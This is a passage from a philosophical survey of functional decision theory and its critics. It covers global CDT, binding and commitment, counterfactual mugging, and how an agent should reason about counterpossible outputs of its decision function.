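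MacAskill suggests that a view he calls Global CDT would give FDT's defenders what they want. A global theory applies one standard to everything we can evaluate, including acts, characters, rules and procedures. In the prisoner's dilemma, a global causal theorist can say that defecting is the right act, at least if the other player would use the money poorly. She can also say that it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates, provided she will face many such dilemmas or other people can tell what she is like and treat her accordingly. MacAskill says the same about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

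According to these verdicts, nobody can both have the right character and always do the right thing. MacAskill accepts this but sees no paradox in it, because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both.

### Parfit, Gauthier, McClennen and Fisher

The idea that a good disposition can lead to an irrational act is older than FDT. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It was rational to take the drug, but what he does while drugged is still irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". MacAskill thinks the label is inaccurate but makes the same distinction.

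David Gauthier rejected the line between rational dispositions and rational acts in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted straightforward maximisers, who do whatever is best for them at each choice, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, even when they could gain by defecting. Since people can often tell the two apart, constrained maximisers can join profitable arrangements that exclude straightforward maximisers. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, and therefore rational to keep one's side of the bargain when the time comes. Parfit's drug is a problem for that last step, because the man's good reason for taking the drug doesn't make his ravings rational.

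Gauthier's argument depends on what a disposition causes other people to do, so it doesn't need dependence through a shared function. It also concerns cooperation, so it gives little guidance to someone facing two boxes alone after the predictor has died. McClennen (1988) points out in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that the claim about dispositions is logically independent of Gauthier's views on which bargains are fair.

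In McClennen's own theory, a resolute chooser carries out a plan because she settled on it, even if she would do something else were she choosing afresh. She must have made the plan first, whereas an FDT agent refuses a blackmailer even if she has never thought about blackmail before.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's account. He judges an act by the disposition behind it, and judges the disposition by its effects from a "critical point", the latest time before the choice that would have been a natural opportunity for the agent's dispositions to take shape. In Newcomb's problem he puts this point before the agent's visit to the predictor, so she should take one box. FDT has no critical point, so an FDT agent needn't ask when her dispositions took shape. Fisher thinks intuitions about cases favour neither his theory nor CDT, but he argues that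 his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. Which theory deserves to be called a theory of rationality is then partly an empirical question.

### Binding

A CDT agent might get the benefits of a good disposition by binding herself in advance. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne show how valuable this can be with a case called *Satan's Apple*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She may eat any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. In Christopher Meacham's version, the pieces have utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for her, and expulsion has a utility of −10.

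If her choice about one piece doesn't influence her later choices, she does better by taking it, whatever she does with the rest. She therefore takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. If she could bind herself to take the first million pieces and then stop, she would eat nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve makes no mistake. They say the inability to bind oneself is "not, we say, a deficiency in rationality", and that rational people who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. (Schwarz reports them as concluding that ideally rational agents need the ability to bind themselves, which goes further than their 2003 draft does.) FDT doesn't automatically save Eve. If she considers her output for piece 37 and takes her outputs for the other pieces as given, as the printed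 formula suggests, she takes piece 37 and, by the same reasoning, all the others. She needs the version of FDT that chooses whole policies, and even then she has no best policy, since she could always have taken one more piece.

They also describe a version in which infinitely many advisers sit in separate cubicles, and each decides about one piece on Eve's behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should take his piece. Binding is useless here because no adviser can bind the rest. But if the advisers all ran the same function, and it ignored the number on the piece, then under FDT, each of them should refuse.

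In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues against an excuse that this treatment of Eve offers standard decision theory. The excuse is that a theory's bad results don't count against it if they affect only agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham replies that giving Eve extra options changes the problem. Omniscience would also help people avoid disasters, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice because omniscient people wouldn't suffer from it. The excuse would be fair if no rule could do better without binding, but Meacham constructs one that can.

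He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, where a problem includes her beliefs at the time. Its value is

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. The agent's initial utility for w is iu(w), and ic(w : s) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows strategy s. She finds the strategy with the highest value and does what it assigns to her present problem. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do, without needing willpower or an earlier plan. Meacham suggests that her initial credences could be those she ought to have with no evidence.

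Meacham's theory is very close to UDT, which Dai had posted on Less Wrong the year before. It differs from FDT in that the agent supposes she follows a certain strategy, which is an ordinary possibility, rather than that a mathematical function returned something else. Schwarz asked why Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't used a supposition of that kind. One answer is that it may not cover enough cases. The colon in Meacham's notation can stand for a causal or an evidential supposition, and on the causal reading, following a strategy doesn't change a forecast that somebody made before the agent was born.

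Meacham admits that his rules have odd results of their own. An alcoholic who likes the company at the local bar does best to go there and not drink. Under cohesive decision theory, she should go, even if she believes she will probably drink once she is inside.

### Does a bound agent choose anything?

Binding can mean having an extra option that takes an agent straight to the result of a plan, or having the willpower to carry out whatever she has planned. Meacham notes that only the extra option helps a follower of CDT. If she plans to do something CDT forbids and then does it by willpower, she has stopped following CDT.

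Schwarz came to the subject while teaching Newcomb's problem to undergraduates. Many of the students who took one box would have done so even if both boxes were transparent, so they weren't reasoning as EDT recommends. They argued that committing to one-boxing makes the million likely. Schwarz agrees that someone who knows about the problem before the prediction is made should bind herself to one-boxing if she can. But he understands binding as turning her future self into an automaton, which takes one box without deciding anything. On his view, a rational agent can't decide to one-box, but she might end up doing it.

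The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses pre-emptive binding, the suggestion that Schwarz answers with Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz notes that one could go further and say that an agent needn't act blindly, but should deliberately choose whatever agents who do well in her situation are disposed to choose. He places Fisher's theory, Meacham's and FDT in the resulting family of theories. A causal theorist can therefore approve of every step except the last, where the agent no longer acts automatically and needs a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

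### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz would rather change an agent's desires than her decision theory. He recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and a chapter of Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* as good accounts of this idea. Skyrms uses models of evolving populations to show how habits such as rejecting unfair offers can persist, even though each rejection leaves the person who rejects the offer worse off. Blackburn argues that a person's utilities must include everything she cares about, so somebody who cooperates out of loyalty is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

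Twins who follow CDT need very little affection for each other to cooperate. Suppose each values a dollar for the other as much as w dollars for herself. If her twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × (1 + w) to her and defecting is worth $1,001,000. If her twin defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 × w and defecting is worth $1,000 × (1 + w). Either way, she cooperates if w is above 0.001, that is, if she values her twin's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent.

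A CDT agent needs much more pride to refuse blackmail. If the blackmailer demands $1,000 and exposure would cost her $1,000,000, she has to value her defiance at over $999,000. That much pride would also make her refuse a blackmailer who threatens everyone regardless of how they will respond, and she would lose $1,000,000. An FDT agent would pay him, because refusing does not prevent such threats.

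Concern for others gives the agent no reason to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor gains nothing from her choice. We could give her a strong distaste for box A, but that would change the problem, in which she wants only money. In Bomb she is the last person alive, and only a very strange preference would make her choose the fire. An engineer can ignore such cases if they are as rare as Schwarz thinks, but that doesn't settle what a person should do if she faces one.

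### What would a CDT agent turn herself into?

Demski replies to MacAskill that distinguishing carefully between acts and procedures clarifies the case for FDT without blocking it. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best actions. CDT and EDT fail this standard. Demski argues that a CDT or EDT agent who could choose a procedure for later problems would choose FDT over her own theory in many of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, whereas an FDT agent would choose FDT.

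Meacham reaches a similar result without mentioning FDT. He asks when a decision rule recommends itself, taking up a question Skyrms raised in 1982. We shouldn't always expect it to. For example, an agent who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget before she bets on it, would rather her later self always bet on heads than follow any sensible theory. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget, to change their desires or to break the rule, and still finds cases where a rule doesn't recommend itself. Before the boxes are in view, EDT favours a strategy of one-boxing in Transparent Newcomb, and before Satan starts, CDT favours a strategy of stopping after 100 pieces. He takes this as a reason to look for another rule, though not a decisive one.

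But a CDT agent who could rewrite herself wouldn't choose FDT. Suppose that on Wednesday she learns she will face two Newcomb problems next week. One predictor studied her on Tuesday and has already filled his box or left it empty. The other will study her on Thursday. Both are right 99% of the time. She compares the rules she could adopt, where p is the probability that Tuesday's predictor filled his box:

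| Date of the forecast | Adopt one-boxing | Adopt two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Thursday | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A CDT agent who can change her own disposition on Wednesday can affect Thursday's forecast but not Tuesday's. So she turns herself into an agent who takes one box if the forecast came after Wednesday and both boxes if it came before. If Tuesday's predictor foresaw this, he left the opaque box empty. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the new agent cooperates with copies of herself made after Wednesday and defects against copies made earlier. Writers on Less Wrong call an agent like this "Son of CDT". An FDT agent takes one box in both cases.

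Binding does not help if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. Meacham observes that a CDT agent who can bind herself still takes both boxes in that case. The case is also a problem for Fisher's theory, because nothing could have shaped her dispositions before she existed. One can move the critical point back to whatever gave rise to her, but it is then no longer an opportunity for her to shape her own dispositions in the ordinary way.

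So Demski is right that a CDT agent would often replace her decision theory, but wrong if he means that she would arrive at FDT. It also isn't clear that a theory is mistaken just because it tells people to abandon it. Parfit's man followed sound advice when he took the drug. An FDT agent would also rewrite herself if she learned that somebody was about to start punishing FDT agents. Demski is cautious about whether FDT is fully stable under this kind of reflection, and claims only that CDT and EDT clearly aren't.

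*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a Less Wrong post that distinguishes having a desirable disposition from acting rationally, quotes a different argument of Yudkowsky's. Rachel has taken both boxes and envies Irene, who took one and is rich. If the predictor rewarded genes, it would make sense for Rachel to envy Irene's, since she can't choose her own. But she envies only Irene's choice, which she could have made herself. A causal theorist will answer that Rachel's box was empty, so taking only that box would have left her with nothing. Rachel has reason to envy Irene's full box, and perhaps the disposition that led the predictor to fill it.

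Demski also applies Global CDT to something MacAskill didn't have in mind, the output of an algorithm for a given input. In Bomb, if we could make the agent's algorithm return "Left", and this also changed the output of the predictor's copy, then "Left" would be the best output. This gives FDT's recommendation by a causal route. MacAskill could agree and still say that taking Left is the wrong act. He could also ask what the intervention is, since changing the agent's brain today wouldn't affect a simulation that a dead predictor ran long ago. One would have to change either something earlier that shaped both or the abstract algorithm itself, and changing an abstract algorithm isn't causation in the usual sense.

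MacAskill treats the question "what should we code into an AI?" as a separate project. He expects its answer to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on facts about the world and on how much computing power the agent has. Demski thinks limits on computing matter less if we ask only what the best output would be in a particular situation. But engineers can't ignore those limits, because they have to build something that runs.

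### A coin fixed by arithmetic

*Counterfactual mugging*, a case from Less Wrong, shows that the value of a disposition can depend heavily on when one evaluates it. A reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs her $100.

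In a harder version, Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. He pays out if the digit is even and asks for $100 if it is odd. The agent has never calculated the digit, and Omega truthfully tells her that it is odd.

If she had expected offers like this before she knew the digit and before Omega made his prediction, then under Global CDT she should have become someone who pays, even though the act of paying would still have been wrong. If she first considers becoming someone who pays after she hears that the digit is odd, doing so can only cost her $100, so both the disposition and the act are wrong under Global CDT. An updateless agent pays, as long as her prior gave each answer a 50% chance.

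The July 2026 proposal that introduced Bomb* treats this as a serious failure of Global CDT, on the ground that an even digit was never a real possibility. But Global CDT gives the same advice to an agent who first thinks about the matter after seeing an ordinary coin land tails, so the problem doesn't come from arithmetic. Global CDT fails to recommend paying because the agent uses her current probabilities, and MacAskill doesn't say whether she should use earlier ones.

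Paying is harder to defend when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. A standard probability function gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. If Meacham's initial credences are like this, they already include the digit, so a strategy of paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing. His agent could then pay in the coin case and refuse in the pi case. A defender of FDT who wants her to pay in both has to say how much arithmetic the prior should leave out. She will still refuse if it leaves out too little, but if it leaves out a great deal, she may have to honour bets about sums she can do in her head.

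### Commitment theory

The same July 2026 proposal is meant to end the dispute by treating the two sides as working in different fields. Its author suggests that defenders of FDT were never doing decision theory, and renames their work "commitment theory". Decision theorists would go on studying which choices are rational, while commitment theorists would study how to make our future selves act irrationally. Everybody agrees that it would be good to precommit to refusing a blackmailer who can predict the refusal. So, the author says, we should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. This "great commitment" is supposed to be good by definition.

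This makes FDT's recommendations easier to understand. In Bomb*, the agent weeps and reaches for the box with the glitter, but finds she can't take it because that would betray her past self. Nobody has to believe that she can change the past or that burning to death is rational. A person could live by such a rule, just as people keep promises to the dead.

The great commitment isn't good by definition, though. On Wednesday, a CDT agent has reason to commit to one-boxing for forecasts not yet made. But the great commitment also covers Tuesday's forecast, because precommitting before that forecast would have been good, and honouring it in that case costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. The author answers that humans almost never face such cases, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough to distinguish someone who makes the great commitment from someone who was always an FDT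 agent. This is probably true of people, but it doesn't help with Bomb*. Omega died long ago, and if he made his prediction before the agent made her commitment, she had no causal reason to include his boxes in it.

If she really can't take the box when her hand stops short of it, she is one of Schwarz's automata, and a causal theorist can agree that becoming one was once a good bet. If she can take it, she still has to decide whether loyalty to her past self is worth dying for. If she values loyalty that much, CDT gives her the same advice, because her desires have changed, as Schwarz recommended. If she doesn't, commitment theory gives her no further reason to burn. The author doesn't consider commitment theory the best way to understand FDT, and thinks it fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions.

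Some of the dispute seems to be about the word "rational". The proposal quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of it to different ideas of what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. MacAskill and Demski could agree that it is good to be someone who refuses blackmail, and that refusing makes a victim worse off once she has been threatened. They might then disagree only about whether to call her refusal rational.

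If a victim had made no commitment and asked what to do without using the word "rational", a causal theorist would still tell her to pay, and a functional decision theorist would still tell her to refuse.

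## What would be true if a mathematical function gave a different output?

When an FDT agent rejects an option, the statement that her decision function outputs that option is mathematically false. To conclude that refusing a blackmailer is better than paying, for instance, she has to know what would happen if her function returned "pay", even though it must return "refuse".

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a theory of such counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, but they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation probably contains a contradiction. FDT agents also need to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change, which people already answer fairly well. But mathematicians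 don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent has to reason from the premise that her function returns "two boxes" even when she is nearly sure that it returns "one box".

### Everything follows from a falsehood

Schwarz looks at how mathematicians use impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds 1. On her supposition, the result would be a prime larger than all of them. This is a contradiction, so she rejects the supposition. While reasoning from it, she accepts "if there were a largest prime, B would be the case" for any B she can derive, however absurd.

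An FDT agent who supposes things the way a mathematician does can derive any conclusion. If her function actually returns "one box", she can use ordinary arithmetic and the supposition that it returns "two boxes" to derive that box B would be empty, that it would hold a million dollars and, in Schwarz's example, that it would hold a round square. She then has no definite payoff for two-boxing to compare with the payoff for one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. That is true on the mathematician's way of supposing, but so is the claim that the curves would have the same properties.

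MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 would be nothing like ours. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so either mathematics as a whole would be radically different or every mathematical claim would be true. He imagines a world with no atoms, no electrons and nothing of value. If every option an agent was going to reject led to such a world, she would have reason to prefer whatever her function already returned, whether one box or two.

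A defender of FDT could answer that the agent should imagine a small change and leave the rest of mathematics alone. But it isn't clear what counts as a small change, as Jack Thompson shows in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post from August 2025 or later. He gives five readings of "6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336". Taken literally, it implies by subtraction that 0 ≠ 0, and then no number equals itself. Or addition might work normally except for that one pair of numbers, in which case (1 + 6288) + 1047 is still 7336 but 6288 + (1 + 1047) is not, so the answer to a sum depends on how the numbers are grouped. The plus sign might stand for some other operation, or "1048" for some other number, or people might write the left side of an equation in base 10 and the right side in base 16. These last three readings change only the notation and leave the truths of arithmetic the same.

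An FDT agent faces the same choice in Newcomb's problem. Her function compares $990,000 with $11,000 and returns the option with the larger payoff. To suppose that it returned "two boxes", she could deny that 990,000 is more than 11,000, that her function picks the larger payoff, or that the payoffs come to those amounts. Each denial would have different consequences, and FDT doesn't specify which one she should make.

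### Can the probabilities be coherent?

Schwarz also doubts that an agent who supposes something impossible still has coherent probabilities. Let A be the false claim that her function returns "two boxes". Let T be some elementary truths of arithmetic from which one can prove that it returns "one box". Let Q be her probabilities once she supposes A.

1. Q(A) = 1, because A is what she supposes.
2. Q(T) = 1, because she is still certain of elementary arithmetic.
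3. T implies that A is false, so Q(A) = 0, which contradicts line 1.

She could avoid the contradiction by giving up line 2, but Schwarz thinks that if she is no longer sure whether 0 = 1, "all bets are off".

Kocurek defends FDT by distinguishing the theorist's logical words from the agent's. A theorist stating the axioms of probability uses "not" and "and" in their classical sense, but an agent supposing something impossible may use them differently. She may accept both A and the sentence she writes as "not A". The theorist can record that she gives each sentence a probability of 1, while his own "not" still follows the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Similarly, the agent can be certain of both T and A, because what she accepts under the supposition needn't conform to the proof that connects them.

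This restores coherence, but the agent still has to reason under the supposition. To get FDT's answer in Newcomb's problem, she has to infer from "my function returns two boxes" that the predictor's model of her does too, without also inferring from arithmetic that her function returns "one box". The axioms of probability don't determine which inferences she should keep.

The dispute about coherence also matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT is covered by a representation theorem. Decision theorists often defend expected utility with these theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if she were maximising expected utility. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce proved one that covers both CDT and EDT, because it leaves open how an agent revises her probabilities when she supposes that she acts in a certain way.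 Yudkowsky and Soares include FDT because, they say, it differs from CDT only in what it says about those revisions.

Schwarz replies that FDT violates the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem, which require that the revised probabilities be coherent and that whatever the agent supposes be certain under the supposition. When an agent evaluates refusing, she should therefore give refusing a probability of 1. But if she faces a blackmailer who predicts correctly 99.99% of the time, and her function outputs "refuse" in response to threats, the probability that she receives a threat and refuses it is only 0.0001.

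The printed formula can avoid these difficulties, but with some drawbacks. If the agent's model has a variable that can take the value "one box" or "two boxes", and contains none of the arithmetic that determines which value is correct, her probabilities are coherent whichever value she sets. She could also meet the certainty condition by treating her function's outputs, rather than her acts, as her options. Joyce's theorem might then apply to her preferences among outputs, but it wouldn't give her a reason to treat outputs as her options. Schwarz considers a representation theorem optional, though he would like to know which of CDT's rules for preferences FDT rejects.

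### How far does the change spread?

Most suppositions are about a particular event at a particular time, such as somebody missing a train, but the claim that FDT returns a certain output for a certain input isn't tied to a time or place. Schwarz says we have no good models of how to suppose general claims like this, even when they could have been true. He asks whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same if this one were different.

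The answer to his question affects what FDT recommends. Suppose an agent will face two Newcomb problems, one with a predictor who is right 99% of the time and one with a predictor who just tosses a coin. If she can change her output for each problem separately, she should take one box in the first and both boxes in the second, for an average total of $1,491,000. If supposing an output for one problem means supposing the same output for the other, she can only compare one-boxing in both ($1,490,000) with two-boxing in both ($512,000). She would then one-box in both, giving up $1,000 in the coin-toss problem because one-boxing earns her more in the other.

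The commenter D, who suggested the case of Alice and Fred, gave Schwarz another example in November 2022. An aircraft has three identical autopilots, and a circuit carries out any command that at least two of them give. Since the other two can always outvote it, a CDT autopilot seems to have no reason to prefer any command. An FDT autopilot supposes that all three give the same command, which looks like an improvement. But if it also supposes that they gave this command on every similar occasion earlier in the flight, it has to imagine a flight that its instruments contradict, and D expected that it would crash the plane.

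Schwarz didn't see why it would crash, because one can evaluate a supposition one knows to be false. But he thought that, on the supposition, the autopilots would presumably have behaved differently in the past. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula suggests a better answer to D. The function takes the agent's observations as input, and the instrument readings change from moment to moment. If only the output for the present readings changes, the imagined flight matches the real one up to now. But this answer assumes that the function's other outputs stay fixed, which is what Schwarz was asking about.

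### Who draws the graph?

Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and revises the agent's probabilities to describe a world in which that sentence is true. The agent could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They say it isn't clear how to define such an operator, so they give the agent a graph that already shows what depends on her function's output. Yudkowsky's earlier sketch of his theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, also uses a causal graph, with nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations.

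The graph prevents the explosion because the agent recalculates only what is downstream of the output, so she never reasons back from "two boxes" to the arithmetic that rules it out. Similarly, a CDT agent imagines acting differently without revising her beliefs about her upbringing.

Deciding where the arrows go is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can solve it. A researcher can test a drug by giving it to half her patients and seeing who recovers, but nobody can make a function return a different output for the same input and then see what predictors do. Mathematical facts also lack an obvious direction. Causes come before their effects, but 6288 + 1048 = 7336 and 7336 − 1048 = 6288 follow from each other, so it is hard to say which should be upstream.

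Kocurek lists several philosophers who extend causal graphs to mathematics by asking which facts explain which others, and their work might settle which way the arrows point. He doubts that one graph would suit every purpose, and suggests that artificial agents could learn which graphs get them the most utility in typical scenarios. But if we trained an agent to maximise its average winnings against accurate predictors, it would learn a graph that led it to refuse blackmail, and Schwarz would reply that average winnings are the wrong test.

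MacAskill says that without an account of these conditionals, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski replies that CDT has the same problem, because it also takes its causal graph as given. He suggests that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two are causally independent. But he admits that if ordinary methods for finding causes gave this result, they would do so only by accident. CDT is also in a better position than FDT here. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that Pearl has given a compelling account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for the other dependencies FDT needs.

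### Impossible worlds

On the standard account of counterfactuals, "if A were true, B would be true" is true when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is true in no possible world, the conditional is true whatever B is, so this account helps FDT no more than the mathematician's way of supposing does. Philosophers such as Daniel Nolan and Francesco Berto add impossible worlds, in which A can be true without everything else being true too.

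An FDT agent then has to know which impossible worlds are most like ours. Suppose her function returns "one box", so the predictor's copy of it returned the same and box B is full. In one impossible world, both her function and the copy return "two boxes". In another, hers returns "two boxes" but the copy still returns "one box", although they compute the same function on the same input. FDT gives the advice its defenders consider right only if the first world is more like ours. The second contains an extra inconsistency, which counts against it, but it also keeps more of what actually happened, including the prediction and the million dollars in the box. Adding impossible worlds allows either ranking and doesn't settle which is correct.

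Kocurek has helped develop an alternative in which people who reason about impossibilities are reinterpreting their words. To evaluate "if FDT returned two boxes, box B would be empty", we look for combinations of an interpretation and a possible world that make the first part true, then check whether they also make the second part true. This too can be done in more than one way. We could let "FDT" name a theory that two-boxes and leave the world as it is, with box B full. Or we could reinterpret "FDT" in the same way but also imagine that the agent follows that other theory and that the predictor foresaw it. Kocurek grants that his account is incomplete, since people consider only a few reasonable reinterpretations out of a vast number.

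### Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics

Demski answers the incoherence argument with logical induction, a method MIRI researchers published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It has many of the advantages of ordinary probability but doesn't require an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows. An agent who uses it can be certain of T without yet being certain that A is false. She can then ask what to expect if A is true, as she would with any other uncertain claim.

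This gives her a conditional probability, but FDT needs a counterfactual. Demski acknowledges that researchers have so far used logical induction to define only a kind of evidential conditional, which is closer in spirit to EDT and agrees with FDT on some problems but not all. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT in a footnote, but say they have no formal definition of probabilities conditional on false logical sentences.

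Bentham's Bulldog gives an example in which the difference matters. Some people are born with a gene that correlates with two-boxing, and the predictor checks only whether the agent has it. To put numbers on this, suppose that 90% of two-boxers have the gene but only 10% of one-boxers do, and that box B holds a million dollars just when the agent lacks the gene. The agent would expect $900,000 if she learned that her function returned "one box", and $101,000 if she learned that it returned "two boxes". On the evidential version, she should therefore take one box. But the gene doesn't compute anything, so by FDT's own standards she should take both, just as she should smoke in the smoking lesion.

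One could count only correlations with the outputs of other algorithms, since a gene isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog replies with a version of the smoking lesion in which an algorithm checks whether the agent has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her smoking is now correlated with an algorithm's output, so the revised theory tells her not to smoke.

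Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* suggests answering both cases by having the agent condition on the starting conditions of her own decision computation. If she knows exactly which function she runs and on what inputs, learning its output tells her nothing more about her genes or her lungs, so the correlation disappears. Like the tickle defence of EDT, this works only for agents who know themselves very well. But an agent who knows her function that well may also be able to calculate its output. She then gives every other output a probability of zero, and ordinary conditional probabilities are undefined given an event with probability zero.

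### Contaminated worlds

Thompson proposes using the explosion instead of preventing it. He calls an imagined world contaminated if it contains a contradiction, because everything is then provable in it. The world is contaminated if we suppose that FDT recommends something it doesn't, but not if we suppose its actual recommendation. So if we could identify and discard the contaminated worlds, only FDT's actual recommendation would be left. Logicians similarly show that a system is consistent by finding one formula it can't prove, since an inconsistent system can prove every formula.

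Thompson calls the idea speculative and says it probably won't work. Nobody has stated FDT as a formal system, and failing to find a proof of consistency doesn't show that something is inconsistent. He also expects trouble from Gödel's and Turing's results on the limits of proof and computation, though he hopes FDT is narrow enough for the method to succeed.

Even without these limits, an agent could not use the method to work out which option is better. If her function returns "two boxes", supposing that it returns "one box" leads to a contradiction, so the method selects two-boxing, as it would select any other output, good or bad. The agent can apply the test only if her function is already fully defined, but the account of counterpossibles was wanted in order to define FDT.

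### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why an FDT agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in the problem she faces, much as Meacham's agent supposes that she follows a certain strategy. That could have been true, since there are possible agents who choose A. They may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT, and they hold this fixed in everything she imagines. Schwarz supposes they have a reason, but they don't give it.

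His suggestion also avoids the confusion he found in their paper between "if I did A" and "if FDT returned A". If they meant the first, FDT would be a special case of CDT, since many causal theorists already evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent did it. Schwarz grants that when a predictor is very reliable, "if you took one box, you would get a million" can be read as true, as Terry Horgan has pointed out. But no such reading helps in the blackmail case, where FDT favours refusing because of situations in which there is no threat to refuse. The victim can suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses without supposing that she is refusing anything now.

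Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar variant, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, and then imitates the best one. They object that the predictor forecasts the output of her actual function. For the forecast to change, she has to imagine that predictors treat her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which reintroduces the counterpossible.

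Their objection assumes that the predictor's forecast is tied to that particular function. If the agent had been different all along, a predictor who forecasts by studying her would have studied a different agent and made a different forecast. Nothing in this scenario is impossible, as long as the imagined difference began before the prediction.

Kocurek makes the point more precisely. Suppose the winning number in a lottery was 7. Somebody who wonders what would have happened if the winning number had been even isn't imagining that 7 is even. In the same way, "my decision algorithm" can mean the particular function that the agent actually runs, or whichever function she would be running. Only the first reading leads to a counterpossible. He argues that the two come to the same thing only given a principle he calls Counterfactual Robustness, along with some modest assumptions. Write δ for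 the function she actually runs, R for whichever function she would be running, and P(X ‖ Y) for the probability of X on the supposition that Y. The principle is

P(R = δ ‖ R returns a) = P(R = δ ‖ δ returns a) = 1

In words, she is certain that she would still run the same function, whatever it returned. Kocurek thinks this is rarely true of people, who don't know which algorithm they use. It may be true of a decision theorist who would follow her theory whatever it recommended, or of an artificial agent that can read its own source code. Artificial agents were part of the original motivation for FDT, so he thinks its defenders still have to deal with counterpossibles.

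But knowing one's source code isn't enough to make the principle true. A program that has read its code can still suppose that its programmers wrote something else, just as a woman who knows her height can suppose that she is taller. In a footnote, Kocurek says that the principle conflicts with Nolan's proposed condition that every possible world, however strange, is more like ours than any impossible one. There are possible worlds in which the agent runs a different function that returns a. If Nolan is right, she should consider those worlds first when she supposes that her algorithm returns a.

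The contingent version therefore seems to be an improvement, but it changes some of FDT's recommendations. In Procreation, the son can suppose that he is the kind of man who has no children while his father stays as he was. He is still born on that supposition, unless he inherited his way of deciding, so he has no child and lives well. Schwarz would count this as progress. But suppose an FDT agent is in a prisoner's dilemma with an alien whose species independently arrived at the same decision function. If the agent had been of a different kind, the alien would have been the same, so the agent has no reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to give up this sort of dependence between unconnected agents, which they illustrate with calculators built by aliens.

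The blackmail victim still refuses and the agent in Bomb still takes Left, provided the predictor would have noticed if they had been different. People who reject FDT because of these recommendations have no reason to change their minds.

### Does CDT need counterpossibles too?

Defenders of FDT often reply that causal theorists imagine impossible things too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a causal theorist who holds the prediction fixed imagines the agent's body taking one box while her decision function still returns "two boxes". They compare this to imagining that a properly working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

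Schwarz denies that CDT requires this. He says that when we consider what would happen if somebody took one box, we also imagine that her decision function returns "one box". He adds that David Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT certainly don't need impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either. Bentham's Bulldog agrees, arguing that CDT doesn't hold fixed the initial conditions that led to the agent's actual choice. So nobody has to imagine her doing one act while those conditions guarantee another.

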